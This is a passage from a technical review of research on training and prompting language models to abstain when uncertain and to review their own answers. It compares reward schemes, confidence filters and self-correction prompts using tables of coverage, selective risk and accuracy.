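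Both signals helped decide when to search. The untrained model got 25.9% of answers exactly right without searching and 28.4% when it searched on every question. Searching only when the trained model's final confidence score was low gave 41.6%, with searches on 48% of questions. Using the marker instead gave 40.9%, with searches on 61%. The final score was more efficient overall, even though it comes after the first answer.

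### Rewarding the choice to abstain

The second kind of rule doesn't require the model to state its confidence. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.5.

A two-valued reward gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, so it can't favour abstaining over answering wrongly. A three-valued reward can score abstentions higher, but this only affects training if some responses abstain. If none do, the size of the penalty for wrong answers cancels out of the training signal. The starting model here already abstained on about 8% of questions when prompted.

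Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on other question sets and on GSM8K. The CRAG results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with search results in its prompt.

| Method | CRAG right | CRAG wrong | CRAG abstained | GSM8K right | GSM8K wrong | GSM8K abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| SFT on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
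| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| SFT on its own reasoning | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| RL, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | – | – | – |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with that reward, TruthRL produced about four fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. TruthRL answered 76% of questions (its coverage), and 26% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk), compared with 92% and 47% for the prompted model.

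On GSM8K, the model that had learned "I don't know" from examples abstained on 91% of problems. Fine-tuning on short factual answers seems to have damaged the ability to solve mathematics problems, since the model fine-tuned only on correct answers got just 16% right. Frequent abstention was therefore probably appropriate, and the 91% rate doesn't show a complete failure to transfer. The model fine-tuned on its own reasoning kept most of its skill but almost never abstained. TruthRL avoided both the loss of skill and the failure to abstain.

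It did less well on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. Llama's wrong answers fell from 73% to 16% of questions, but it answered only 15% correctly and abstained on the rest. It therefore scored slightly below the zero it would have got by abstaining on every question.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which move the threshold to 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. They concluded that 0 worked best, but their test score also gave 0 for an abstention, which favours the model trained that way. If the test had given half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would have scored 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the one trained with 0. The best training reward depends on how much an error harms the user.

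### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, extend that idea by training a separate model for each penalty. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

They trained Qwen3.5 4B on hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark and Qwen3 1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They also tested the medical models on MedQA, whose questions are much longer and describe patients.

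| Penalty λ | Threshold | MATH coverage | MATH selective risk | MedMCQA coverage | MedMCQA selective risk | MedQA coverage | MedQA selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 11.4% | 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 93.9% | 6.7% | 53.8% | 40.7% | 75.6% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 21.1% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 87.0% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% |
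| 10 | 0.91 | 65.6% | 4.2% | 0.4% | – | 0.5% | – |

Higher penalties reduced both coverage and selective risk, including on the new medical questions. With a penalty of 5, the model answered only 6% of MedMCQA questions correctly, compared with 50% with no penalty. On MATH, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed 19 right answers and about 2.5 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but not if it is only five times as bad.

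A single model given the penalty in its prompt would be more convenient than separate models. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on MATH with penalties drawn at random from the same five values. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6. A model whose behavior doesn't depend on the stated penalty earns the most reward by adapting to the average, and this model seems to have ended training close to that strategy.

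They also compared their method with RLCR on MATH, letting the RLCR model answer only when its confidence reached the threshold. The two scored almost the same at a penalty of 0. At a penalty of 10, the separately trained model averaged 0.35 points per question, compared with 0.17 for RLCR. The fixed threshold explains part of this difference. With a lower threshold of 0.83, the RLCR model would have scored about 0.23 at the same penalty. Choosing the threshold on graded answers could have closed about a third of the gap without training another model.

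### When the model stops answering

A large penalty can make a model abstain on every question. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this most clearly on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. When they trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 of these puzzles with a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on all of them.

A better policy than always abstaining was available. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered, well above the 95% needed at a penalty of 20. It would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle at that penalty, while the model that always abstained scored zero.

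The training record suggests how this happens. Around step 80, the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10%, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. Early in training, a model makes many errors and often runs out of space before finishing. Both lose points, so abstaining is the better choice. If the model still answers occasionally, the rewards for correct answers can lead it to answer more often. But once it abstains on every attempt at a puzzle, all the rewards are equal and nothing encourages it to try again.

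The medical model with a penalty of 10 also abstained on more than 99% of questions, but that may have been sensible. Its threshold for answering was 0.91, and none of the other medical models was right on more than 87% of the questions it answered. When a model abstains on everything, a developer therefore needs to know whether any group of its answers would have been accurate enough to meet the threshold.

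Less extreme models can also abstain too often. The puzzle model with a penalty of 1 abstained on 19.5% of puzzles and got 77.5% right. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again each time it abstained, up to 64 times, abstentions fell to 0.5% and right answers rose to 92.5%. About four in five of the extra answers were right, well above the threshold of 0.5. Many of its abstentions followed one failed attempt at a puzzle it could solve.

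### When ordinary RL harms calibration

In experiments by Damani and colleagues, ordinary RL lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high. On new tasks, accuracy barely improved and the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model gave almost every answer a confidence between 85% and 100%, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The error on new tasks rose less for Qwen3 8B, from 0.28 to 0.29.

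*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3 4B, trained in different ways on the same seven tasks. RL narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by improving accuracy, but it didn't make the confidence more informative. SFT gave an AUROC of 0.88 and a calibration error of 0.03, while RL gave an AUROC of 0.81. The model's developers had already used RL on it, so the SFT result suggests that later SFT can repair the damage RL does to a model's confidence.

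The effect depends on when and how one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same mathematics problems in three ways. In SFT, the model imitated a larger model's correct solutions. In RL, it earned a reward for right answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions while the larger model supplied a target for each token. Li and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, so the model never stated its confidence as a number.

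The first column below shows how well the model's confidence before any reasoning predicted whether it would solve a problem. The second shows accuracy after a vote among many complete solutions, and the third shows accuracy after a vote that includes only the most confident 10% of them.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote of all solutions | Vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
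| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

RL produced the worst confidence before reasoning and the most useful confidence afterwards. Its early AUROC of 0.32 means the model was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. These early scores were still informative, because reversing their ranking would give an AUROC of 0.68, better than any other model in the table. Once the RL model had committed to an approach, its confidence on right and wrong solutions separated quickly.

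Distillation had the opposite problem. The model's confidence was useful early in the reasoning, but later the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. The SFT model kept a steadier gap between the two, so its confidence could be used to abandon bad solutions early. On one set of competition problems, stopping the least confident attempts raised the SFT model's accuracy from 19% to 27% while using 30% of the tokens.

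These results come from one small model and four mathematics benchmarks, three of them short, but they help explain why a model's stated confidence can be useless after ordinary RL while its token probabilities remain informative. Damani and colleagues found the same pattern on HotpotQA, where the ordinary RL model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.72 for the probability of its answer tokens. On mathematics, the answer probabilities reached only 0.52, so they are not always informative.

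*CALIBER* (2026) describes a reward for stating one confidence before reasoning and another afterwards. Models trained this way on mathematics had lower calibration error on science and trivia questions than models trained to give a single confidence, though they were still noticeably miscalibrated.

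## Direct comparisons of training, prompting and an outside threshold

Most experiments on prompting, SFT and RL use different models and questions from one another, so their results can't show which method works best. Two studies from late 2026 each compare several methods on the same questions. Terven and colleagues test a prompt, four RL recipes and two kinds of filter on a 14-billion-parameter model. Moon tests prompts, fine-tuning and a filter, mainly on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

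With a filter, the model gives its best answer to every question. A separate step then estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the system shows the answer only if the estimate is above t. This is an outside threshold because the system, not the model, decides whether to show the answer, and the model doesn't need to be given t.

With an outside threshold, each answer has one fixed estimate, so raising t can remove answers but never add any, and coverage cannot rise. This is not guaranteed for a prompted or trained model, because changing t changes its prompt and may change its behaviour in unexpected ways.

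However, orderly coverage doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 for a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. At t = 0.75, the system shows them all and scores an average of 0.15 points less per answer than if it had abstained.

### Prompt, RL and filters on one model

Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. They scored an abstention as 0, so the average score is the gain over always abstaining.

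The prompt stated t and told the model to answer only if its probability of being right was higher. All four RL recipes used this prompt and sampled eight responses at a time, but they differed in how they computed the reward:

- Recipe A compared the responses in two groups of four.
- Recipe B compared all eight together.
- Recipe C did the same as B, but trained on each question at three thresholds instead of one.
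- Recipe D did the same as C, but always used t = 0.75 in the reward, whatever the prompt stated.

The simple filter used the original model's P(True), calibrated on 500 graded answers. The trained selector was a LoRA adapter that learned to predict correctness from 8,000 graded answers, four to each of 2,000 questions. It then went through the same calibration. Both filters screened the same answers from the original model.

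The table averages gain and coverage over the two thresholds and, for trained methods, over three runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Gain, TriviaQA | Coverage | Selective risk | Gain, NQ-Open | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| RL, recipe A | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
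| RL, recipe B | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| RL, recipe C | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| RL, recipe D | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| P(True), uncalibrated | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| P(True), calibrated | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
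| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

The prompted model answered far too often. RL made it much more cautious, but only recipe C had a positive average gain on TriviaQA, and that gain was small. The trained selector did best on both datasets, but no method beat always abstaining on NQ-Open.

The selector's lead over the calibrated filter takes a different form at each threshold.

| Dataset and threshold | Filter coverage | Filter risk | Filter gain | Selector coverage | Selector risk | Selector gain |
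|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | +0.048 | about 41% | 16.2% | +0.077 |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | +0.000 | 20.9% | 11.3% | +0.008 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.060 | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.002 | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |

The gain is coverage × (accuracy of the answers shown − t). For the filter on TriviaQA at t = 0.65, that is 0.402 × (0.77 − 0.65) = 0.048. At that threshold, the selector showed about as many answers as the filter and made fewer errors. Almost all of the selector's extra coverage came at t = 0.85, where the filter showed two of its 2,000 answers.

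The selector improved the gain on TriviaQA with all three seeds, by an average of 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026). It also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for P(True).

Having more graded answers doesn't explain this on its own. When Terven and colleagues used the selector's 8,000 labels to adjust the original P(True) scores, the result was almost identical to the simple filter's. The adjustment could stretch or shift the scores but not reorder them, whereas the selector could learn new features of the question and answer.

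### What the RL runs leave open

The differences between the RL recipes were inconclusive. Matching the reward to the threshold in the prompt, which is the difference between C and D, increased the gain by 0.036 on average. But the differences for the three seeds were +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019, and the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to +0.084. The intervals for the other two comparisons also included zero.

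None of the recipes taught the model to respond much to the threshold t. Terven and colleagues tested the methods at six thresholds on the same 200 TriviaQA questions. Between t = 0.60 and t = 0.95, the prompted model's coverage fell from 78% to 75% and recipe C's from 30% to 25%. The selector's coverage fell from 46% to 1%, and its gain was positive at every threshold. All four RL recipes had negative gains at thresholds of 0.75 and above.

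An earlier round of experiments gives clearer evidence that the reward matters. Terven and colleagues compared a reward that depended on the threshold with one that gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Across three models and two datasets, the threshold reward raised average scores by 0.13 to 0.45. Penalising errors therefore helped a great deal, although the choice among recipes A to D made no reliable difference.

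The training budgets were also unequal. Each RL run used 504 questions, and the 12 runs took 23.7 hours in total. The selector used 2,000 questions, but its three runs took 1.9 hours, plus time to generate the answers. On these results, the selector is the better choice at this budget, but a longer or better-tuned RL run could change the ranking.

Grading is a smaller concern. The automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a reference list. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that had been marked wrong. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so it does not give an overall error rate. Correcting those grades barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it moved the selector's gain from −0.012 to −0.004, close enough to zero that the result there is uncertain.

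### A line that causes abstention

Terven and colleagues tested a prompt that both offered models the option to abstain and stated when to use it. Moon's experiments separate the effects of these two parts. The main set of models was 12 versions of four open models, taken at three stages of training. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA.

One prompt contained the threshold rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. Another added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate.

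| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. When t was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although it should have risen.

With the line, the model already abstained on 93% of questions, so its rate had little room to rise. But that can't explain the result without the line. It also can't explain why the rates of four other models rose by at most 3.4 points, since those models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line.

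Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the line, one version of OLMo 3 7B broke the expected order on 40% of questions, for example by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. The average across the 12 versions was 13.5%. Such decisions could not come from a fixed estimate of the model's chance of being right.

The wording of the rule made more difference than the value of t. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that allowed "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%.

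Moon then tested whether the models were failing to estimate their chance of being right or failing to compare it with the threshold t. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should change the decision for answers with a stated probability of, for example, 60% or 80%, but not 20% or 95%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

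The models averaged 0.18 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one, which fits Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that models handle a bet better without a question attached. Some models' choices depended about as much on their own judgement of the answer as on the stated probability, so the test doesn't completely isolate the comparison step.

An outside threshold avoids that step. Moon had the models answer every question and applied the threshold t to their calibrated P(True). The table compares the results with those from the prompt that offers "I abstain".

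| t | "I abstain" line: coverage | Selective risk | Gain | Outside threshold: coverage | Selective risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 18% | +0.025 | 46% | 29% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 16% | +0.008 | 17% | 18% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 19% | −0.005 | 4% | 11% | +0.001 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 0.5, where the prompt withheld many answers worth giving. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be reliable. The prompt is a reasonable substitute for the threshold when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, because it happens to make these models answer only a few questions, most of them correctly.

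The advantage at 0.5 probably comes from answering more questions, not from choosing them better. When Moon kept the same number of answers under both methods, P(True) did not clearly select more accurate ones.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Fine-tuning might make a model apply the threshold t when a prompt can't. Moon tested this on OLMo 3 7B with threshold-conditioned abstention tuning (TCAT), which trains a LoRA adapter on 2,276 TriviaQA questions.

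The model first answered each question, and Moon used the model's calibrated P(True) to estimate the probability p that the answer was right. Each question then appeared in training with four prompts. One prompt had no rule and another told the model never to abstain. The model learned to repeat its own answer for both. The other two prompts stated a threshold t of 0.5 or 0.9, and the model learned to repeat its answer if p was above t and say "I don't know" otherwise. If p was 0.7, for example, the model learned to answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9.

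Moon later trained a second version, TCAT-dense, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares the coverage of both adapters with that of an outside threshold calibrated on training questions. An asterisk marks thresholds used in the adapter's training.

| t | TCAT | TCAT-dense | Outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64%* | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31%* | 27%* | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
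| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0%* | 0%* | 1% |

TCAT answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although 0.3 is the more lenient threshold. Its coverage then fell from 31% at 0.5 to 4% at 0.6. One reason may be that only 3.3% of the training examples at 0.9 contained an answer. The model could do well on those examples by always abstaining, and it had only one other threshold to learn from.

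At t = 0.75, TCAT did not reliably beat always abstaining. It also did not beat the best of three prompts. One prompt offered "I abstain" as an option, one gave eight worked examples, and one asked for a confidence before the decision. The original model under the plain rule had a gain of about −0.06, and the adapter improved on this by abstaining on almost everything.

TCAT-dense was much more orderly. Its coverage fell steadily as t rose, and it beat always abstaining at the unseen thresholds 0.4 and 0.6, though it still gained nothing at 0.75. It also failed a test that Moon had fixed beforehand. The test required its decisions at an unseen threshold to match the outside threshold's decisions at that value better than the outside threshold's decisions at neighbouring trained values. This is a stricter test than whether the model abstains sensibly. TCAT-dense was also trained on 50% more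 examples and with only one seed, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

The outside threshold scored higher than either adapter at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. It fell slightly below always abstaining at 0.9.

Both adapters became less cautious when the prompt's wording changed. Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question at t = 0.75, and coverage rose from 1% to 93–94% for TCAT and to 93% for TCAT-dense. The same line had raised the original model's coverage from 38% to 97%, so training did not fix a weakness the model already had. When the prompt stated points instead of a threshold, TCAT answered 32–42% of questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

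TCAT also seems to have learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones this model gets wrong. Moon trained another adapter using labels from a different model, and that adapter selected answers about equally well.

Qwen2.5-7B did better than OLMo 3 on both counts. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, TCAT raised its gain from about −0.01 to +0.02, and the model's own labels worked better than another model's. Qwen was confident in more of its answers, so 29% of its examples at t = 0.9 contained an answer, compared with 3.3% for OLMo. This gave it more chance to learn when to answer and when to abstain at a strict threshold. The result comes from one seed and 500 questions, but it shows that not every model fails as OLMo 3 did.

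Moon also tried training the models to state p as a number. On OLMo 3, two of the three adapters gave almost every answer a confidence of 29%, which is useless for choosing between answers. Qwen learned to use a range of values, and a threshold on its stated confidence gave a gain of about 0.02 at 0.75, similar to TCAT's.

### When the calibration questions don't match

An outside threshold has its own version of the transfer problem, because the same raw score can mean something different on harder questions.

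Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has more obscure questions. At t = 0.75, the system showed 29% of its answers, and the average gain was −0.066. The formula for gain implies that only about 52% of those answers were right. The prompt with the "I abstain" line had a gain of +0.005 on the same questions.

Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA did much less harm. The estimates were too low, so the system withheld some answers it should have shown. At t = 0.5 it still beat the prompt by 0.104, and at 0.75 it did about as well. Estimates that are too low are safer at a high threshold because, at 0.75, withholding a right answer loses 0.25 points, while showing a wrong one loses 0.75.

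The trained selector had the same problem when Terven and colleagues moved it from TriviaQA to NQ-Open without recalibrating it. It ranked answers much better than the simple filter, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65, which made the problem smaller. But its scores were still miscalibrated, and only 66% of the answers it showed at t = 0.85 were right.

A developer can recalibrate with graded answers to the new kind of question, and may not need many. When Moon calibrated OLMo 3's outside threshold on 100 training answers, it did worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75. With 200 it did better, and using all 2,540 helped only a little more. Calibration matters even when the dataset stays the same. With raw P(True), the 12 main models averaged 0.10 points below always abstaining at the 0.75 threshold.

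### Better answers or better abstentions

Training can also change the answers themselves, which complicates any comparison with a filter. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two effects. If a model answers a share c of the questions, its selective risk is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

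Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 40 answers, of which 80% were wrong. That removes 32 errors and leaves 18 among 60 answers, a risk of 30%. If a trained model withholds equally well but also corrects six of the remaining errors, 12 errors are left and the risk is 20%. The trained model gives more reliable answers but is no better at deciding when to abstain.

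The researchers applied this to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL withheld an answer. A filter based on how much the meanings of repeated answers varied reached 84.6%. A weaker filter based on token probabilities reached 59.5%, and comparing TruthRL with that filter alone would have made it look much better at abstaining. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from correcting answers.

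They then used RL to train the models for accuracy alone and added an outside threshold afterwards. The threshold used a probe of the model's activations, which they refitted after training. The table shows average selective risk with coverage matched to each trained method. UCPO is an RL method that adjusts its rewards during training to keep the model from abstaining too often.

| Method trained to abstain or express doubt | Its own risk | Original model with outside threshold | Accuracy-trained model with outside threshold |
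|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Combining accuracy training with an outside threshold did best on average, but its lead over TruthRL was small and depended on the model. Across three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, the combined method reduced risk by about 5 points relative to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B and did slightly worse on the other two models.

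An outside threshold has a clearer advantage in control, because an operator can choose the coverage without retraining. With TruthRL, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset when the abstention reward was raised from −0.5 to +0.5, a change that should have made the models answer much less often.

The mathematics experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues are the main evidence in favor of training. Models trained for one penalty each changed their coverage substantially, and at high penalties they outperformed a threshold applied to RLCR's stated confidence. An outside threshold depends on the quality of its confidence signal, so a model trained for a single known penalty may do better when that signal is weak.

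### Evidence from larger models

The largest model trained in these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, and most of the questions have short factual answers. Tests of larger models cover prompting and outside thresholds, but don't include versions of those models trained to abstain.

Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models explicit penalties of 1 to 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to stated thresholds, so the result may depend on the model or the wording.

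*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows how much the prompt can matter at this size. The researchers told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated percentage. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of the 20 paraphrases they then tried, 13 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o responded to the threshold but set its cut-off too high. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

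Outside thresholds do help larger models. Wang and colleagues applied one to the stated confidence of ten released models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every model's average score across all penalties improved, with GPT-5 mini rising from 0.25 to 0.32 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.37 to 0.39. Nine of the ten scored higher than they would have by always abstaining. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, all ten had scored lower than that at high penalties with the same method.

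A larger model can sometimes do as well without an outside threshold. In Moon's tests at t = 0.75, OLMo 2 32B had a gain of 0.083 under the plain threshold rule, compared with 0.076 for an outside threshold. Adding the "I abstain" line made it abstain on 98% of questions and cut the gain to 0.002. But under the plain rule, the model abstained on 36% to 40% of questions whether t was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, so its good result at 0.75 doesn't mean it was following the threshold.

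## Experiments that ask models to check their work

A filter can withhold a wrong answer but cannot replace it with a right one. A self-check might, and the simplest way to get one is to ask for it. Researchers have tried several kinds of request:

- A review prompt asks the model to look over its answer and revise it.
- Verification questions make the model check facts one at a time.
- The word "Wait", added when the model is about to finish, makes it keep reasoning.
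- Instructions to a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs, ask it to write tests or reproduce a bug.

Any of these can make a model check more often. The harder test is whether it fixes wrong answers without spoiling right ones.

### "Review your answer"

One team reported in an early experiment that asking a model to review its answers raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that such gains depended on an answer key. The earlier experimenters had compared each answer with the key and asked the model to review only the wrong ones.

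Huang and colleagues had the model answer, look for problems in its answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. They ran this procedure with and without the answer key.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviews with key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
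| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | – | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | – | 37.5% | 36.5% |

The answer key prevents right answers from being revised, and it also shows the model when its current answer is wrong. Suppose a program replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with one of the other four options at random, and tried another if that was wrong too. It would find the right option half the time, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% by reviewing its answers, so most of the gain could have come from ruling out wrong options.

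Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. The wording of the request affected how far accuracy fell. After one review, Llama 2 got 43.5% of the mathematics problems right when asked to report "any serious problems" and 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. Both scores were lower than on its first attempt. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on only 200 questions per dataset, so drops of a point or two mean little, but the large drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are not noise.

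Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier successes. In one writing task, the review prompt contained instructions that the original prompt lacked. When they put those instructions in the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and a review lowered the score to 75.1%. Some comparisons also didn't account for the number of responses each method used. Copies of ChatGPT that debated their answers got 83.0% of mathematics problems right using nine responses, while a simple vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%.

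### Where a second look helps

Newer models are better at checking their work. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a review prompt and no outside feedback. The models' average accuracy rose on every benchmark.

The table shows two of the models. Solving a satisfiability problem means finding true or false values that make a logical formula true. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The last two columns are shares of the answers that were wrong or right at first, calculated from the published rates.

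| Test | First answer | After review | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite** | | | | |
| Satisfiability | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 1% |
| Extra Hard, open answers | 38.2% | 43.4% | 24% | 25% |
| Extra Hard, multiple choice | 42.0% | 47.8% | 27% | 23% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| **Gemini Pro** | | | | |
| Satisfiability | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
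| Extra Hard, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Extra Hard, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Gemini Pro is version 2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam and version 3 on the other tests.

Satisfiability problems are hard to solve but easy to check, because the model can substitute its values into the formula. When models reviewed their answers to these problems, they corrected many wrong answers and almost never made a right answer wrong. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the average gain from review also tended to be larger where other models had rated the answers easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

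The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are much weaker evidence that models can detect their errors. Flash Lite improved by seven points while abandoning half of its right answers, which was possible because it had so many wrong answers to change. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11.0% to 13.5% while abandoning 77% of its right answers. Its revised answer was right 23% of the time after a right first answer and 12% of the time after a wrong one, so it was doing little more than answering again. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviews with a vote among independent answers, which debate had failed to beat.

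A model asked to check its work can also revise nearly every answer without distinguishing good ones from bad. In the word game Codenames, Haiku changed its clue on about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Reviews seem to help less with open-ended work. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Automatic graders identified the invalid questions, and the model explained each failure and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But this share could not fall, because the models replaced only the questions marked invalid, much as models in the early experiments replaced only the answers marked wrong using the answer key.

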